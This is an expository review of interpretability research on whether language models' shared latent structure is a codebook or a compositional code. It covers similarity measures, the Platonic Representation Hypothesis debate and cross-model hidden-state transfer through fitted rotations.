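# Testing whether the latent structure language models share is a codebook or a compositional language

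## What separates a codebook from a compositional language

A language model is a neural network that predicts how a text continues. It splits the text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers), and passes the vectors through a series of layers, each of which recomputes them. The vector for one token at one layer is called a hidden state, and its length varies between models. *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs* (Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) studies Qwen2-0.5B, which has 24 layers and hidden states of 896 numbers, and OLMo-7B, which has 32 layers and hidden states of 4,096 numbers.

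A vector of 896 numbers is a point in a space of 896 dimensions, and all the hidden states a model can have at a given layer make up a latent space. *The Latent Space* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses the name for the whole family of these spaces across the layers. The layout of a latent space comes from training, not from an engineer's design. Separately trained models still develop partly similar layouts, by measures such as whether the same items are neighbours in both.

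Researchers can use this resemblance to transfer a hidden state from one model, the sender, to another, the receiver. The two models' spaces may differ in size and in how their axes are oriented, so the transfer needs a map, which is a function fitted on examples that turns the sender's vectors into vectors the receiver can use. *A Negative Result on Cross-Model Activation Transfer in a Pythia Multi-Hop Setting* (2026) uses a linear map from Pythia-160M to the larger Pythia-410M. The translated vector either replaces the receiver's own hidden state at one layer or is scaled down and added to it, and the receiver continues computing from there.

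If one simple map translates many items between two latent spaces, the spaces must share some organisation. That shared structure could be quite limited. A naval codebook gives each message a number, and a ship can send only the messages on the list. English speakers can say things nobody has said before, because listeners know the words and how they combine. Successfully transferring a vector to another model is compatible with either kind of structure.

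### Codebooks and pockets

A codebook assigns a vector vᵢ to each of N items. The sender transmits item i as vᵢ, and the receiver decodes a vector x by choosing the i that minimizes the distance ‖x − vᵢ‖. The position of vᵢ only identifies the item, so the code would work equally well if the vectors were shuffled among the items and both sides knew the new assignment.

Engineers have long compressed signals with codebooks, and machine learning has adopted the method. In *CtD* (2026), a sender network conveys features of an image to a receiver, replacing each vector it computes with the closest "word" in a learned codebook. In a later stage of training, the sender combines those words into phrases. So a codebook can hold the parts of a compositional code. The question for language models is whether the codebook also contains entries for whole messages.

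A codebook also has to be shared by the side that writes codes and the side that reads them. *Perfect Reconstruction Cannot Show Whether Two Codebooks on a VAE's Latent Space Agree* (2026) points out that Claude Shannon's 1948 theory of communication assumed this. Nothing guarantees it inside a learned model, where each side divides the latent space in its own way. The paper measures their agreement as the probability that both sides give the same vector the same code.

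Nearest-entry reading cuts the latent space into regions, one around each vᵢ. "Pocket" is a convenient word for a region in which the receiver reads every point as the same item; it is not an established technical term. The closest published notion is the "stable region" of Janiak and colleagues. They took the hidden states A and B that a model computes for two prompts, moved from A to B in a straight line in 50 steps, fed each intermediate point to the remaining layers and measured how far the output had shifted. For unrelated prompts the output hardly changed at first, then jumped, then hardly changed again. Larger models and longer training made the jump sharper, and untrained models had none. (Gemma was an exception among the model families they looked at.)

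In *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026) found much the same thing with a different probe. The model's layers stretch the space between two hidden states from real text, forming a kind of barrier. Artificial vectors with matching statistics have no such barrier, and barrier height alone is enough to distinguish real pairs from artificial ones almost perfectly (0.938 to 0.996 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing). In Llama 3 8B Instruct, they found one basin for refusing a request and another for complying. Moving a single token's hidden state into the refusal basin was enough to make the model refuse a harmless request.

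When a vector is transferred between models, a receiving model with pockets can produce the right answer even if the vector was translated poorly, so a successful transfer is weaker evidence than it looks. Having pockets does not make a model a codebook, however. *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* (2026) reports that networks respond differently to small pushes along candidate feature directions than along baseline directions, though it acknowledges that the flat response to small pushes may reflect general robustness rather than error correction. If correction does work feature by feature, colour and shape could each have their own pockets and still combine freely.

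### Compositional codes

In a compositional code, the vector for a whole equals a function g applied to the vectors for its parts, with one g for all wholes:

v(red circle) = g(v(red), v(circle)), v(blue square) = g(v(blue), v(square)), and so on.

The simplest g is addition. Andreas (2019), in *Measuring Compositionality in Representation Learning*, states the condition for a game in which a speaker network describes coloured shapes to a listener. The definition comes from the semantics of natural language, where g maps the meanings of words to the meaning of a phrase. *Are Representations Built from the Ground Up?* (2022) applies it to language models by finding the single function that best predicts the vectors of many two-part phrases from the vectors of their parts.

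The definition has a serious problem, which is that it allows g to be a lookup table. Andreas gives a short proof. If every whole has a unique breakdown into parts, g can be defined to map those parts to whatever vector the model uses for the whole, and the fit is perfect. Any codebook of coloured shapes therefore satisfies the definition. Zadrozny, in *Minimum Description Length and Compositionality*, makes the same complaint about theories of meaning generally and calls the standard definition "formally vacuous".

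The remedy is to commit to a restricted g, such as addition, a linear map or a small network, before looking at the results. The researcher also has to name the parts. *Defining and Generating Compositional Structure* (2026) notes that grammars characterise compositionality only after someone has specified the constituents, the rules and the domain.

Elmoznino, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2024), in *A Complexity-Based Theory of Compositionality*, try to do without hand-picked restrictions by measuring how long a description the code needs. Write Z for the whole collection of vectors, W for the "sentences" of parts that describe them, and K for the length of the shortest computer program that produces something. Their measure is

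C(Z) = K(Z) / K(Z | W).

The numerator is large when the code can express many different things. The denominator measures what is left to specify once the sentences are known, which is the rule g and any errors it leaves. C is small when g is a lookup table, because the table makes the denominator huge, and large when g is short and accurate. Nobody can compute K exactly, so in practice the measure has to be approximated. The measure treats compositionality as a matter of degree, which seems right because English is mostly compositional but still contains idioms such as "kick the bucket".

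### The counting argument

With 20 colours and 50 shapes, a codebook for all coloured shapes needs 20 × 50 = 1,000 entries, whereas a compositional code needs 20 + 50 = 70 parts and one rule for combining them. Adding 10 sizes increases the codebook to 10,000 entries and the parts to 80. More generally, Elmoznino and colleagues note that a table for sentences of M words from a vocabulary of V words has V^M rows, whereas storing one vector per word takes V vectors.

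If g is addition, learning the vectors also takes fewer examples. One coloured shape as an anchor, 19 others that differ from it only in colour and 49 that differ only in shape determine all 1,000 vectors, because each remaining vector is the anchor plus a known colour step and a known shape step. A researcher can therefore use those 69 examples to predict the other 931 vectors, then check the predictions. Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2026) give the general form of this count in *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models*. They also prove that, when each attribute has two values, simple linear readouts can transfer reliably to unseen combinations under standard training only if the vectors are sums of one component per attribute and the steps for different attributes are at right angles.

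A network under pressure to use fewer resources need not become compositional, because the outcome depends on which resource is scarce. *Distributed Representations* (Olah, 2023) compares ways in which on-off neurons could represent coloured shapes. Ten neurons have 1,024 patterns, enough to give each of 1,000 coloured shapes its own pattern, while using one neuron per colour and per shape takes 70. A mixed code could use five neurons for colour and six for shape. A dense code uses fewer neurons, but a later layer can no longer pick out most colours or shapes with a simple weighted sum.

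There is some evidence that language models' representations can be described compactly. In *Geometric Signatures of Compositionality Across a Language Model's Lifetime*, Lee, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2024) generated sentences from 12 word categories, then tied neighbouring words into fixed pairs, which cut the free choices per sentence from 12 to 6. The models' hidden states lay on curved surfaces of roughly ten dimensions, regardless of the size of the latent space, and in trained models the number of dimensions tracked how freely the words combined. However, a low number of dimensions doesn't show what the composition rule is.

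### A four-item example

Two invented models with two-dimensional latent spaces show the difference in miniature.

| | Red circle | Red square | Blue circle | Blue square |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | (0, 0) | (1, 0) | (0, 3) | (1, 3) |
| Model B | (0, 0) | (1, 0) | (5, 3) | (5, 4) |

Both models give each item its own point, so a nearest-entry reader makes no mistakes in either. The step from circle to square, measured on the red items, is (1, 0) in both models. Adding it to blue circle in model A gives (1, 3), which is the point for blue square. In model B it gives (6, 3), which is at distance 1 from blue circle and about 1.41 from blue square, so the reader still returns "blue circle".

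A researcher could easily miss this when testing transfer from A to B. A map consisting of a matrix and a shift, fitted on every item except blue square, reproduces the other three perfectly but sends A's blue square to (6, 3), which B decodes incorrectly. The same kind of map, fitted on all four items by least squares, misses each target by only about 0.35, so the nearest entry is always the right one. This simple map therefore scores four out of four, even though B has no common step from circle to square. Only testing on a held-out combination, whose parts both appear in the fitted items, reveals that B lacks this step.

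Neuroscientists use a test with the same logic. Fascianelli, Battista and colleagues (2024), in *Neural representational geometries reflect behavioral differences in monkeys and recurrent neural networks*, explain it with red and blue circles and triangles. They train a linear decoder to report shape on the red items only, then test it on the blue ones. In model A above, the halfway line between the red shapes also separates the blue ones. In model B, both blue items fall on the same side of the line, so the decoder is at chance. Fascianelli and colleagues applied the test to recordings from two monkeys that did a task equally well, and found a difference that their performance did not show. While the cue was on the screen, one monkey's neurons encoded the cue's shape in a form that carried over between conditions, and the rule in a form that did not. In the other monkey, the rule carried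 over instead.

Zeng and Wang (2026), in *Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models*, applied this test to language models using a game in which the correct responses to four nonsense words all reverse without warning. A player who grasps the hidden context can correct every response after a single error. In sessions where models did this, their hidden states encoded the context in a geometry that carried over between conditions, mostly in the higher layers. Lower layers already encoded the identities of the individual words. Training the higher layers towards that geometry made such sessions 2.7 times as common, which suggests that the geometry helps models make the inference and isn't only a by-product.

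An ordinary decoder, trained on all the items, is much weaker evidence. Olah gives the example of a code with a separate neuron for each pair of colour and shape. A linear decoder can easily find "red" in this code by adding up the neurons for red shapes, although no part of the code stands for red alone.

### Grades between the extremes

Between a pure codebook and something like a language lie several abilities that a researcher can test separately.

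| Grade | What has to work | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying known points | The receiver recognises items that took part in fitting the map | "Red circle" arrives as red circle |
| Placing unseen points | The map puts a new item in the right place | A map fitted on other animals delivers "otter" |
| Adding attributes | The receiver reads a held-out combination of known parts | Blue and square each took part, but never together |
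| Binding roles | The message records which item fills which role | The nurse treated the pilot, and not the reverse |
| Applying operators | One operation works on any suitable item | Negation turns "open" into "not open" |
| Chaining | The result of one step serves as input to the next | The birthplace of the author of a given book |

The grades are ordered roughly by difficulty, but a code can fail an early grade and pass a later one. Chaining is the clearest case. A receiver with a codebook of books, authors and towns and a table of single-step facts can go from a book to its author to the author's birthplace. Replacing the result of each step with the nearest codebook entry even helps, because it removes small errors. But this code need not support a new combination of colour and shape.

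Conversely, a code that adds attributes perfectly can still fail to represent roles. Wattenberg and Viégas (2024), in *Relational Composition in Neural Networks*, imagine a duck perched on a capybara. Adding the duck and capybara vectors gives the same sum as for a capybara perched on a duck. One repair is to multiply the two vectors by different matrices before adding them, r = Ax + By, so that swapping the animals changes the result. Another is to use tensor products. Negation is also a problem for addition. If "not" added a fixed vector n, applying it twice would give x + 2n instead of x.

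Success is often partial within a single grade. Uselis and colleagues measured how well a sum of one component per attribute accounts for vision models' vectors, with 1 being a perfect score. The models scored between 0.4 and 0.6, compared with 0.12 to 0.42 for a random baseline, and those with higher scores also did better on unseen combinations. These results don't closely match either model A or model B above.

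*Learning a non-linguistic code for inferred rules from reward* (2026) describes a similar middle ground in messages that one network learned to send another about which operations to carry out. The networks communicated single operations most accurately, pairs less accurately and new triples least accurately. A fresh receiver that learned the code from the messages alone solved 11 to 15 percent of the new triples, depending on how the sender had learned, compared with 0.4 percent when the experimenters shuffled the messages between episodes. This suggests that the messages contain something reusable, although most new triples still fail. The study also shows that a held-out combination can produce a transformation already seen in training. Only 6 of the 212 held-out pairs of operations produced a new one, so the test relied on triples.

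### Why interpretability depends on the answer

If whole messages are codebook entries, interpretability researchers can work out what the numbers inside a network mean by compiling a finite dictionary. *Codebook Features* (2023) forces language models' hidden states through a learned codebook so that people can inspect the codes one at a time, and the models still predict text well. But a finite dictionary may still be unclear. *The Interpretability of Codebooks in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning is Limited* (Eaton, Balloch and colleagues, 2024) found codes in a game-playing system that were inconsistent and not guaranteed to be unique.

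A compositional code can have a shorter dictionary, with 70 entries instead of 1,000, and Olah considers this critical to any hope of understanding networks in detail. But interpreting the code also requires the rules for combining entries. An observer who finds "duck", "capybara" and "perched on" in a hidden state, but has no rule for order, cannot tell which animal is on top.

Overlooking a composition rule can also undermine attempts to control a model. Wattenberg and Viégas describe a hypothetical layer that takes the previous token's vector, transforms it by a matrix A, and adds the result to the current token's vector. Toxic content then appears along a direction v when it comes from the current token and along Av when it comes from the previous one. A researcher who finds only Av and subtracts it does not remove the current token's toxicity.

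## Measuring how alike two models' representations are

Before transferring anything, most studies compare the two latent spaces. They run both models on the same n items, record a hidden state for each item from each model, and score how similarly the models arrange the items. This needs no map between the spaces, because the score depends only on relations among items within each model.

One common score uses mutual nearest neighbours. For each item i, let N_A(i) be the k items whose vectors lie closest to it in model A, and N_B(i) the same for model B. The score is the average fraction of neighbours that the models share:

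mKNN = (1/n) Σᵢ |N_A(i) ∩ N_B(i)| / k.

Identical neighbourhoods give 1, and unrelated models average k/(n − 1).

Centred kernel alignment (CKA), which *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (2019) introduced for comparing networks, uses all pairs of items and takes account of distances. After subtracting each model's mean vector, let K_ij be the inner product of items i and j in model A, and L_ij the same in model B. Then

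CKA = Σ K_ij L_ij / √(Σ K_ij² · Σ L_ij²).

CKA is 1 when one space is a rotated and uniformly rescaled copy of the other. *Unraveling Syntax* (2025) points out that a high value does not show which features the models share.

Both scores can mislead about recombination, as the four-item example shows. Model A's coloured shapes form a rectangle, but in model B the step from circle to square differs between red and blue. In both models, each item's nearest neighbour is the other shape of the same colour, so the models agree completely at k = 1. CKA is also nearly perfect, because the gap between red and blue dominates both layouts. Model C is model A stretched tenfold along the shape axis, which moves blue square from (1, 3) to (10, 3).

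| Compared with model A | mKNN (k = 1) | CKA | Common step from circle to square? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model B | 1 | 0.98 | No |
| Model C | 0 | 0.20 | Yes |

Model C's representations still form a rectangle, and a single matrix maps A's representations onto them without error. But each item's nearest neighbour in C has the same shape, not the same colour, so the neighbour score drops to zero. By both measures, the model that cannot recombine is therefore more similar to A.

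### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

Much of the recent debate about these measures concerns *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024). The paper proposes that neural networks trained on different data, for different objectives and even on different modalities (such as text and images) are converging on one statistical model of reality. The name compares images and sentences to the shadows in Plato's allegory of the cave, where prisoners see only the shadows of things.

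Huh and colleagues support the claim with an idealised argument. Suppose a network learns to tell observations that occur close together in time from observations drawn at random. Its best solution makes the inner product of the vectors for a and b equal, up to a constant, to

log [P(a | b) / P(a)],

which is large when a and b occur together more often than chance. If every event has exactly one picture and one description, pictures and descriptions have the same co-occurrence statistics, so networks trained on either should end up with the same inner products. The endpoint of this argument is a table of pairwise similarities, and it leaves open whether the items are built from parts.

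Huh and colleagues also found that, among 78 vision models, those that did well on more tasks had more similar representations. To compare across modalities, they gave images from Wikipedia to vision models and the captions to language models, then computed mKNN. Better language models matched vision models more closely, but the score only reached 0.16. Chance is about 0.01 for the 10 neighbours and 1,024 pairs they used, so 0.16 is well above chance but far below the maximum of 1. They left open whether the remaining gap was noise or a sign of major differences.

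### Calibration against chance

The first major revision was *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, February 2026), which identified two ways larger models get higher scores without being more alike.

One source of inflated CKA scores is the width of the vectors. Long random vectors are nearly at right angles to each other, so with few items, the tables K and L look alike simply because both consist mostly of their diagonals. In an extreme case from *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (Tang, Wu and colleagues, 2026), two unrelated sets of 200 random vectors, each 8,192 numbers long, had a CKA of 0.976. A "debiased" version, which leaves out the diagonals and corrects for sample size, gave 0.001.

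The other is depth. Studies often compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best score, so deeper models are more likely to get a high score by chance.

Gröger and colleagues corrected for both by shuffling which caption went with which image and repeating the entire analysis, including the search for the best pair of layers. Many shuffles give a threshold c that chance exceeds about 5 percent of the time. The calibrated score is

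max((s − c)/(1 − c), 0),

where s is the original score. They applied this to 204 pairs of a language model and a vision model, using the same 1,024 captioned images as before. The correlation between CKA and the language model's capability fell from 0.86 to 0.45, whereas for mKNN it stayed near 0.85. A version of CKA that responds only to short distances found no alignment after calibration. Models therefore agreed on which items were neighbours without agreeing on how far apart the neighbours were. Gröger and colleagues called their narrower claim, that networks converge on shared local neighbourhoods, the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis.

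Even the neighbourhoods were coarse. Ten neighbours out of 1,024 items are the nearest one percent, and two models may agree on them only because a small collection contains nothing closer. In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) enlarged the collection to 15 million items while keeping k at 10, and the score between a vision model and a language model fell from 0.135 to 0.008. In the larger collection, the nearest neighbour of a car might be a car in the same pose for a vision model, and a caption naming the same make of car for a language model.

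Two language models resemble each other much more than a language model resembles a vision model. Pairs of models from the same modality still scored 0.35 to 0.62 in the larger collections. Six language models ranked the similarities among captions within a category almost identically (correlations of 0.94 to 0.98). So the dispute over images and text is a poor guide to how much two language models share.

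### Which items are related, and how far apart they are

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, September 2026) objects that the Aristotelian comparison changed two things at once. mKNN is local and ignores distances between neighbours, whereas CKA is global and depends on them. The paper introduces measures that separate the effect of locality from the effect of using distances.

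For a global measure without distances, they used the minimum spanning tree, which is the shortest set of links that connects all the items. A tree on n items has n − 1 links, and the score is the fraction of links that the two models' trees share. They then added distances to both the tree score and mKNN by weighting each shared link by

w = exp(−|log d_A − log d_B| / t),

where d_A and d_B are the link's lengths in the two models after rescaling. A smaller t is stricter. At t = 0.1, a 10 percent mismatch in length reduces a link's weight to about 0.39.

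For the same 204 model pairs, You and colleagues found that both scores fell at nearly the same rate as they demanded closer agreement on distance:

| Strictness | Neighbour score remaining | Tree score remaining |
|---|---|---|
| Distances ignored | 100% | 100% |
| t = 1 | 85.6% | 83.0% |
| t = 0.1 | 39.2% | 34.9% |
| t = 0.01 | 5.8% | 5.5% |

The fall is unsurprising, since a smaller t lowers every imperfect weight. The rise in similarity with model capability also flattened, which is more informative. When distances were ignored, all 204 pairs scored above chance on both measures. You and colleagues concluded that models converge on which items are related, locally and globally, but much less on the distances between them.

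Shi, Han and colleagues give reason to doubt the global half of that conclusion in *From Plato to Aristotle* (October 2026). They point out that every minimum spanning tree links each item to its nearest neighbour. Such links made up about 88 percent of those that the vision and language models shared, so the tree score mostly repeats the neighbour score. In the four-item example too, the trees of models A and B share the two links within colours and differ in the one that joins red to blue.

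Shi and colleagues also question the evidence against global convergence. Chance CKA varies across layers, so when the best score over all layers is calibrated, the layer with the highest chance similarity sets the threshold. That threshold can rise faster with model size than the score does. In the LLaMA-1 family, which has only three sizes, calibration changed the correlation between size and CKA from 0.68 to −0.85. When Shi and colleagues compared fixed layers instead, using the original study's preprocessing, calibration did not reverse the trend in any of the four families they examined. Whether models converge globally is therefore still an open question.

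The disagreement about distances appears to be real. If one model merely stretched long distances more than the other, some increasing function would convert one set of distances into the other. Shi and colleagues fitted such functions and found that they explained almost nothing beyond what a straight-line fit did, so the models disagree about particular pairs of items.

### The comparison with untrained models

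Usama and Chang, in *Convergence Without Understanding* (May 2026), found that untrained models' representations were more alike than those of trained models. On 800 reasoning problems, 14 trained language models had an average CKA of 0.612, while randomly initialised versions had 0.864. They infer that much of the similarity comes from the shared transformer architecture rather than from what the models have learned, and that training makes models less alike.

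Usama and Chang used plain CKA on vectors with more entries than there were problems, so chance similarity probably inflated the scores. Tang and colleagues used debiased CKA with 200 questions and got the opposite result. Seven unrelated pretrained models averaged 0.69, while randomly reinitialised versions of them averaged 0.46.

However, chance cannot explain all of the similarity between untrained models. In Usama and Chang's data, untrained models also shared more nearest neighbours than trained ones (0.592 against 0.435), where chance would give less than 0.01. A plausible explanation is that an untrained network still gives similar vectors to prompts with similar wording, so two such networks place the same prompts near each other.

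Other results disagree on whether training makes models' representations more alike. *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026) also found higher CKA at middle layers between untrained versions of Qwen2 and FLAN-T5 than between the trained versions. *The Platonic Defense* (2026) found that trained self-supervised encoders were 30 to 100 times more aligned than untrained ones.

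Even if the figures of 0.864 and 0.612 are accurate, they don't show that the trained models' similarity is left over from their architecture. Untrained models could agree about wording and trained models about meaning, and a single score would not distinguish the two. *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer* provides some evidence for this. None of 20 tests found that related items clustered together in the untrained models, so that pattern required learned weights. The comparison does justify a control, however. A researcher who reports high similarity as evidence of learned structure should report the same measure for untrained versions.

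Measured similarity also depends on which layers are compared. Usama and Chang divided each model at the layer where a simple decoder could first predict whether the model's answer would be correct. CKA averaged 0.875 before that point and 0.274 after it.

### A theory of which levels are shared

*A Theory of Platonic Representations in Language Models* (Doshi, Zhou and colleagues, October 2026) uses artificial languages to offer an explanation of why separately trained models share structure, and why they share it mostly in their middle layers. A grammar generates each sentence as a tree, expanding a symbol at the top into lower symbols until it reaches the words. Two languages share the upper rules but have different lower rules and symbols. A sentence and its translation therefore have the same upper tree, which stands for meaning, but differ in vocabulary and local syntax.

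The best way to predict the next word in such a language is to work up from the words to estimates of the higher symbols, then back down to the next word. If a network's layers carry out these steps in order, its middle layers hold the information that the languages share. The representations of translations should then be most similar in the middle layers, and more similar when the languages share more levels. Transformers trained on the artificial languages showed this pattern, even when a separate model was trained on each language.

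The theory also predicts that translations should look more alike after we remove from each layer whatever a linear function of the previous layer can predict, because what remains is newly computed and more abstract. Doshi and colleagues found this in most layers of Mistral-7B and OLMo-3-7B when they compared English with Polish and with Romanian.

The two languages could have similar neighbourhoods without using the same directions. In a single model trained on both, a linear decoder for a shared symbol transferred from one language to the other only if the model's training data included enough mixed-language sentences. Without them, more data made the neighbourhoods similar, but the decoder never transferred substantially.

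In the theoretical network, the shared structure has parts because Doshi and colleagues gave each hidden state a separate block of numbers for each level of the tree. The trained transformers' similarity curves across layers resemble that network's, but a less orderly code with the same neighbourhoods could also produce such curves.

### Neighbourhoods, offsets and use

Shared neighbourhoods rule out a codebook whose entries each model has placed at random, but not one that places similar items near each other. Two models with that layout would have matching neighbours, and a slightly misplaced vector would usually decode to a related item, but neither model would need a rule for building new combinations.

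Additive recombination needs shared offsets. The step from circle to square must be the same for red and blue items in the receiver, and the map must turn the sender's step into the receiver's. High similarity between models cannot establish this, because two copies of model B would score 1 on every measure even though the step differs between red and blue items in both.

Low similarity cannot rule it out either. Shi and colleagues studied linear autoencoders, networks that encode an input and then reconstruct it. The reconstruction stage can undo any invertible matrix the encoder applies, so training without further constraints leaves that matrix undetermined. In the limit of unlimited data, none of 500 pairs of runs met the thresholds for agreement on neighbours, distances or CKA. Yet in theory a single matrix converts one run's vectors into the other's and preserves every common step,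 just as stretching model A into model C does.

Evidence about directions is more relevant. *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings* (2025) reports that the vectors language models assign to tokens often have similar relative orientations. It also reports that steering vectors, which researchers add to a model's hidden states to change its behaviour, can be transferred between models with latent spaces of different sizes. A steering vector is useful only if adding it has a similar effect on many inputs, which is part of what additive recombination requires. But the transfer result doesn't test whether two vectors combine correctly.

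None of these comparisons shows that a model uses the structure it shares. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues on philosophical grounds that the Platonic hypothesis needs a more task-based analysis, because correlation alone does not determine what a representation is about. Usama and Chang trained a decoder to predict from one model's hidden states whether its answer would be correct. The decoder was 66 percent accurate on other models, compared with 62.9 percent for always guessing the more common outcome. When they removed the relevant directions from a model's hidden states, only 1.5 to 5.5 percent of its answers changed. This is weak evidence that models ignore shared information, since a model can answer without using a prediction of its own success. But it shows why researchers have to change a hidden state and observe the answer to learn whether the model uses the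 information a decoder finds there.

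## Showing that a receiver can use a transmitted point

A receiver model completes the prompt "The capital of Germany is" with "Berlin". A researcher takes a sender model's hidden state for "France", translates it with a map, and puts it in place of the receiver's hidden state for "Germany". If the answer becomes "Paris", the receiver has used the sender's vector. This example comes from *Plato's Key* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a Stanford study of 12 language models.

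### The swap procedure

1. Choose items that both models know. Cheng and colleagues used only facts that both models recalled unaided, since a receiver that doesn't know the capital of France can't answer "Paris" whatever vector it gets.
2. Record each model's hidden state for each item at the same place in the text. For a name that spans several tokens, this is the last one, where the model has read the whole name.
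3. Split the items into training, validation and test sets. If "France" is in the training set with its capital and in the test set with its language, the map has already seen France, so all the facts about one subject must go into the same set.
4. Fit a map on the training items.
5. Use the validation items to choose which layer of the sender to take vectors from and which layer of the receiver to put them into. Choosing on the test items would inflate the result, just as picking the best of many layer pairs inflates similarity scores.
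6. Swap on the test items, and count how often the receiver gives the answer that belongs to the sender's item.

Two comparisons help to interpret the count. A random map shows how often the right answer appears by chance. A self-swap, in which the receiver gets its own hidden state for "France", shows the best result to expect. Even self-swaps often fail, probably because the swap changes only one token at one layer, so later tokens can still get information about "Germany" from earlier layers.

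### Fitting a rotation

The map in *Plato's Key* consists of a rotation R and a single scale factor s. "Rotation" here includes mirror images, so R can be any matrix that preserves lengths and angles. Let each column of Z_A be the sender's hidden state for one training item, minus the sender's mean μ_A, and let Z_B be the same for the receiver. Finding the R and s that bring sRZ_A as close as possible to Z_B is called the orthogonal Procrustes problem, and it has an exact solution.

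Write ‖Z‖² for the sum of the squares of all entries of Z, and tr for the sum of a matrix's diagonal. Because R preserves lengths, the squared error is

‖Z_B − sRZ_A‖² = ‖Z_B‖² + s²‖Z_A‖² − 2s tr(RᵀZ_BZ_Aᵀ).

Only the last term depends on R, so the best rotation is the one that makes the trace as large as possible. A standard factorisation, the singular value decomposition, gives Z_BZ_Aᵀ = UΣVᵀ, where U and V are rotations in the above sense and Σ is diagonal with entries σᵢ ≥ 0. Substituting this gives

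tr(RᵀUΣVᵀ) = Σᵢ σᵢWᵢᵢ, where W = VᵀRᵀU.

W is a product of rotations and therefore a rotation itself, so none of its entries exceeds 1. The sum is largest when every Wᵢᵢ equals 1, which makes W the identity matrix and gives R = UVᵀ. (If the sender's vectors are longer than the receiver's, R has to drop some dimensions. The same formula then still maximises the trace but may not exactly minimise the error.)

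There are two natural choices for the scale. The one that minimises the squared error is s = Σσᵢ / ‖Z_A‖². Cheng and colleagues instead used s = ‖Z_B‖ / ‖Z_A‖, which gives the translated vectors the same overall spread as the receiver's own. A new sender vector z then becomes

μ_B + sR(z − μ_A).

The least-squares scale is smaller unless the fit is perfect, because pulling uncertain predictions towards the mean reduces the average error. By construction, it has the lower error on the training items, but it transferred significantly worse in 13 of 20 model pairs and better in none. A vector too near the mean may be unlike anything the receiver normally computes.

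A map that brings vectors closer to their targets isn't necessarily more useful to the receiver. *LatentPort* (2026) reached a similar conclusion when it passed the recurrent memory of a 4-billion-parameter model to a 9-billion-parameter one, although other differences between its conditions complicate the comparison. *A Negative Result on Cross-Model Activation Transfer in a Pythia Multi-Hop Setting* also reports that transfer failed even though a linear map fitted well.

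### Alternatives to a rotation

Ridge regression allows any matrix T and minimises ‖Z_B − TZ_A‖² + λ‖T‖², where the second term discourages large entries. It can stretch some directions more than others. A small neural network can also bend the space. Cheng and colleagues compared these and other maps with their rotation on the same 20 model pairs, counting the pairs in which each map did significantly better or worse:

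| Map | Better than the rotation | No significant difference | Worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ridge regression, rescaled | 4 | 13 | 3 |
| Rotation after whitening | 2 | 13 | 5 |
| Ridge regression | 1 | 8 | 11 |
| Small neural network | 1 | 8 | 11 |

(Whitening rescales a space so that the vectors spread equally in all directions.) Rescaling makes ridge regression perform as well as the rotation, which again suggests that vector length matters.

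We also learn more about the models when a rotation succeeds, because a rotation can only work if the two arrangements already match, whereas a sufficiently flexible map could rearrange the sender's space to suit the receiver. In the four-item example, a general matrix and shift fitted on all four items mapped model A to model B, and every item was decoded correctly. The best rotation and scale got the two blue items right but swapped the two red ones.

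Relative representations avoid fitting a map at all. Moschella, Maiorca and colleagues (2022), in *Relative representations enable zero-shot latent space communication*, chose m items as anchors and described every other item by its similarity to each anchor:

r(x) = (cos(x, a₁), cos(x, a₂), …, cos(x, a_m)),

where cos is the cosine of the angle between two vectors. Rotation and uniform rescaling leave angles unchanged, so two spaces that differ only in those ways assign the same coordinates to an item. Moschella and colleagues tested this on about 20,000 words in two separately trained sets of word vectors, using 300 anchors. A word's closest match in the other set was usually the word itself (a mean reciprocal rank of 0.94 to 0.98, where 1 means always). But the overlap between the two sets of neighbours was only 0.34 to 0.39 out of 1. The two spaces therefore agreed well enough to identify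 words, even though they disagreed about many of the neighbours.

The original method's randomly chosen anchors can be redundant, and the angles it measures change if one space is a shifted or unevenly stretched version of the other. Svendsen, Jakobsen and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Relative Representations with Learned Anchors and Whitened Inner Products*, made each anchor a learned weighted average of items and measured similarity after whitening. In one test, they trained a classifier to tell positive from negative product reviews using one language's model, then tested it on French reviews from a French model. It scored about 92, compared with 67–69 using the original method and 93.8 for a classifier trained directly on the French model. However, sorting reviews into two classes doesn't require much precision.

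A frozen language model cannot take a list of similarities as a hidden state, so some receiving component must first be trained on relative coordinates, as the classifier was here. These results are therefore evidence that models share an arrangement of vectors, but showing that an existing model can use another's vectors requires swapping them in.

### Results from *Plato's Key*

*Plato's Key* uses 12 models from eight families, with 1.5 billion to 27 billion parameters. Cheng and colleagues tested 20 sender–receiver pairs on 8,800 facts covering 16 relations between a subject and an answer, including capitals and authors. They fitted the map for each pair on fewer than 5,000 facts.

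| | Median of 20 pairs | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Self-swap | 55% | 44–65% |
| Rotated vector from the sender | 41% | 34–46% |
| Best control for each pair | not given | 0.6–2.2% |

The controls, which included random and shuffled rotations, rule out the possibility that any vector of a suitable length produces the answer. Across model pairs, the rotated vectors did between 60 and 93 percent as well as the pair's own self-swap. The lowest result (Qwen2.5-14B to Qwen2.5-1.5B) and the highest (Llama-3.1-8B to Llama-3.2-3B) both came from pairs within a family. The highest raw accuracy, 46 percent, came from a pair in different families, GLM-4-9B to Llama-3.1-8B, so the method does not depend on the models sharing a family.

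The swap happens at the subject's last token in the early to middle layers. According to earlier research on factual recall, this is where a model forms the representation that later layers use to look up the answer. The sender would then supply "France" and the receiver would retrieve "Paris" from its own weights.

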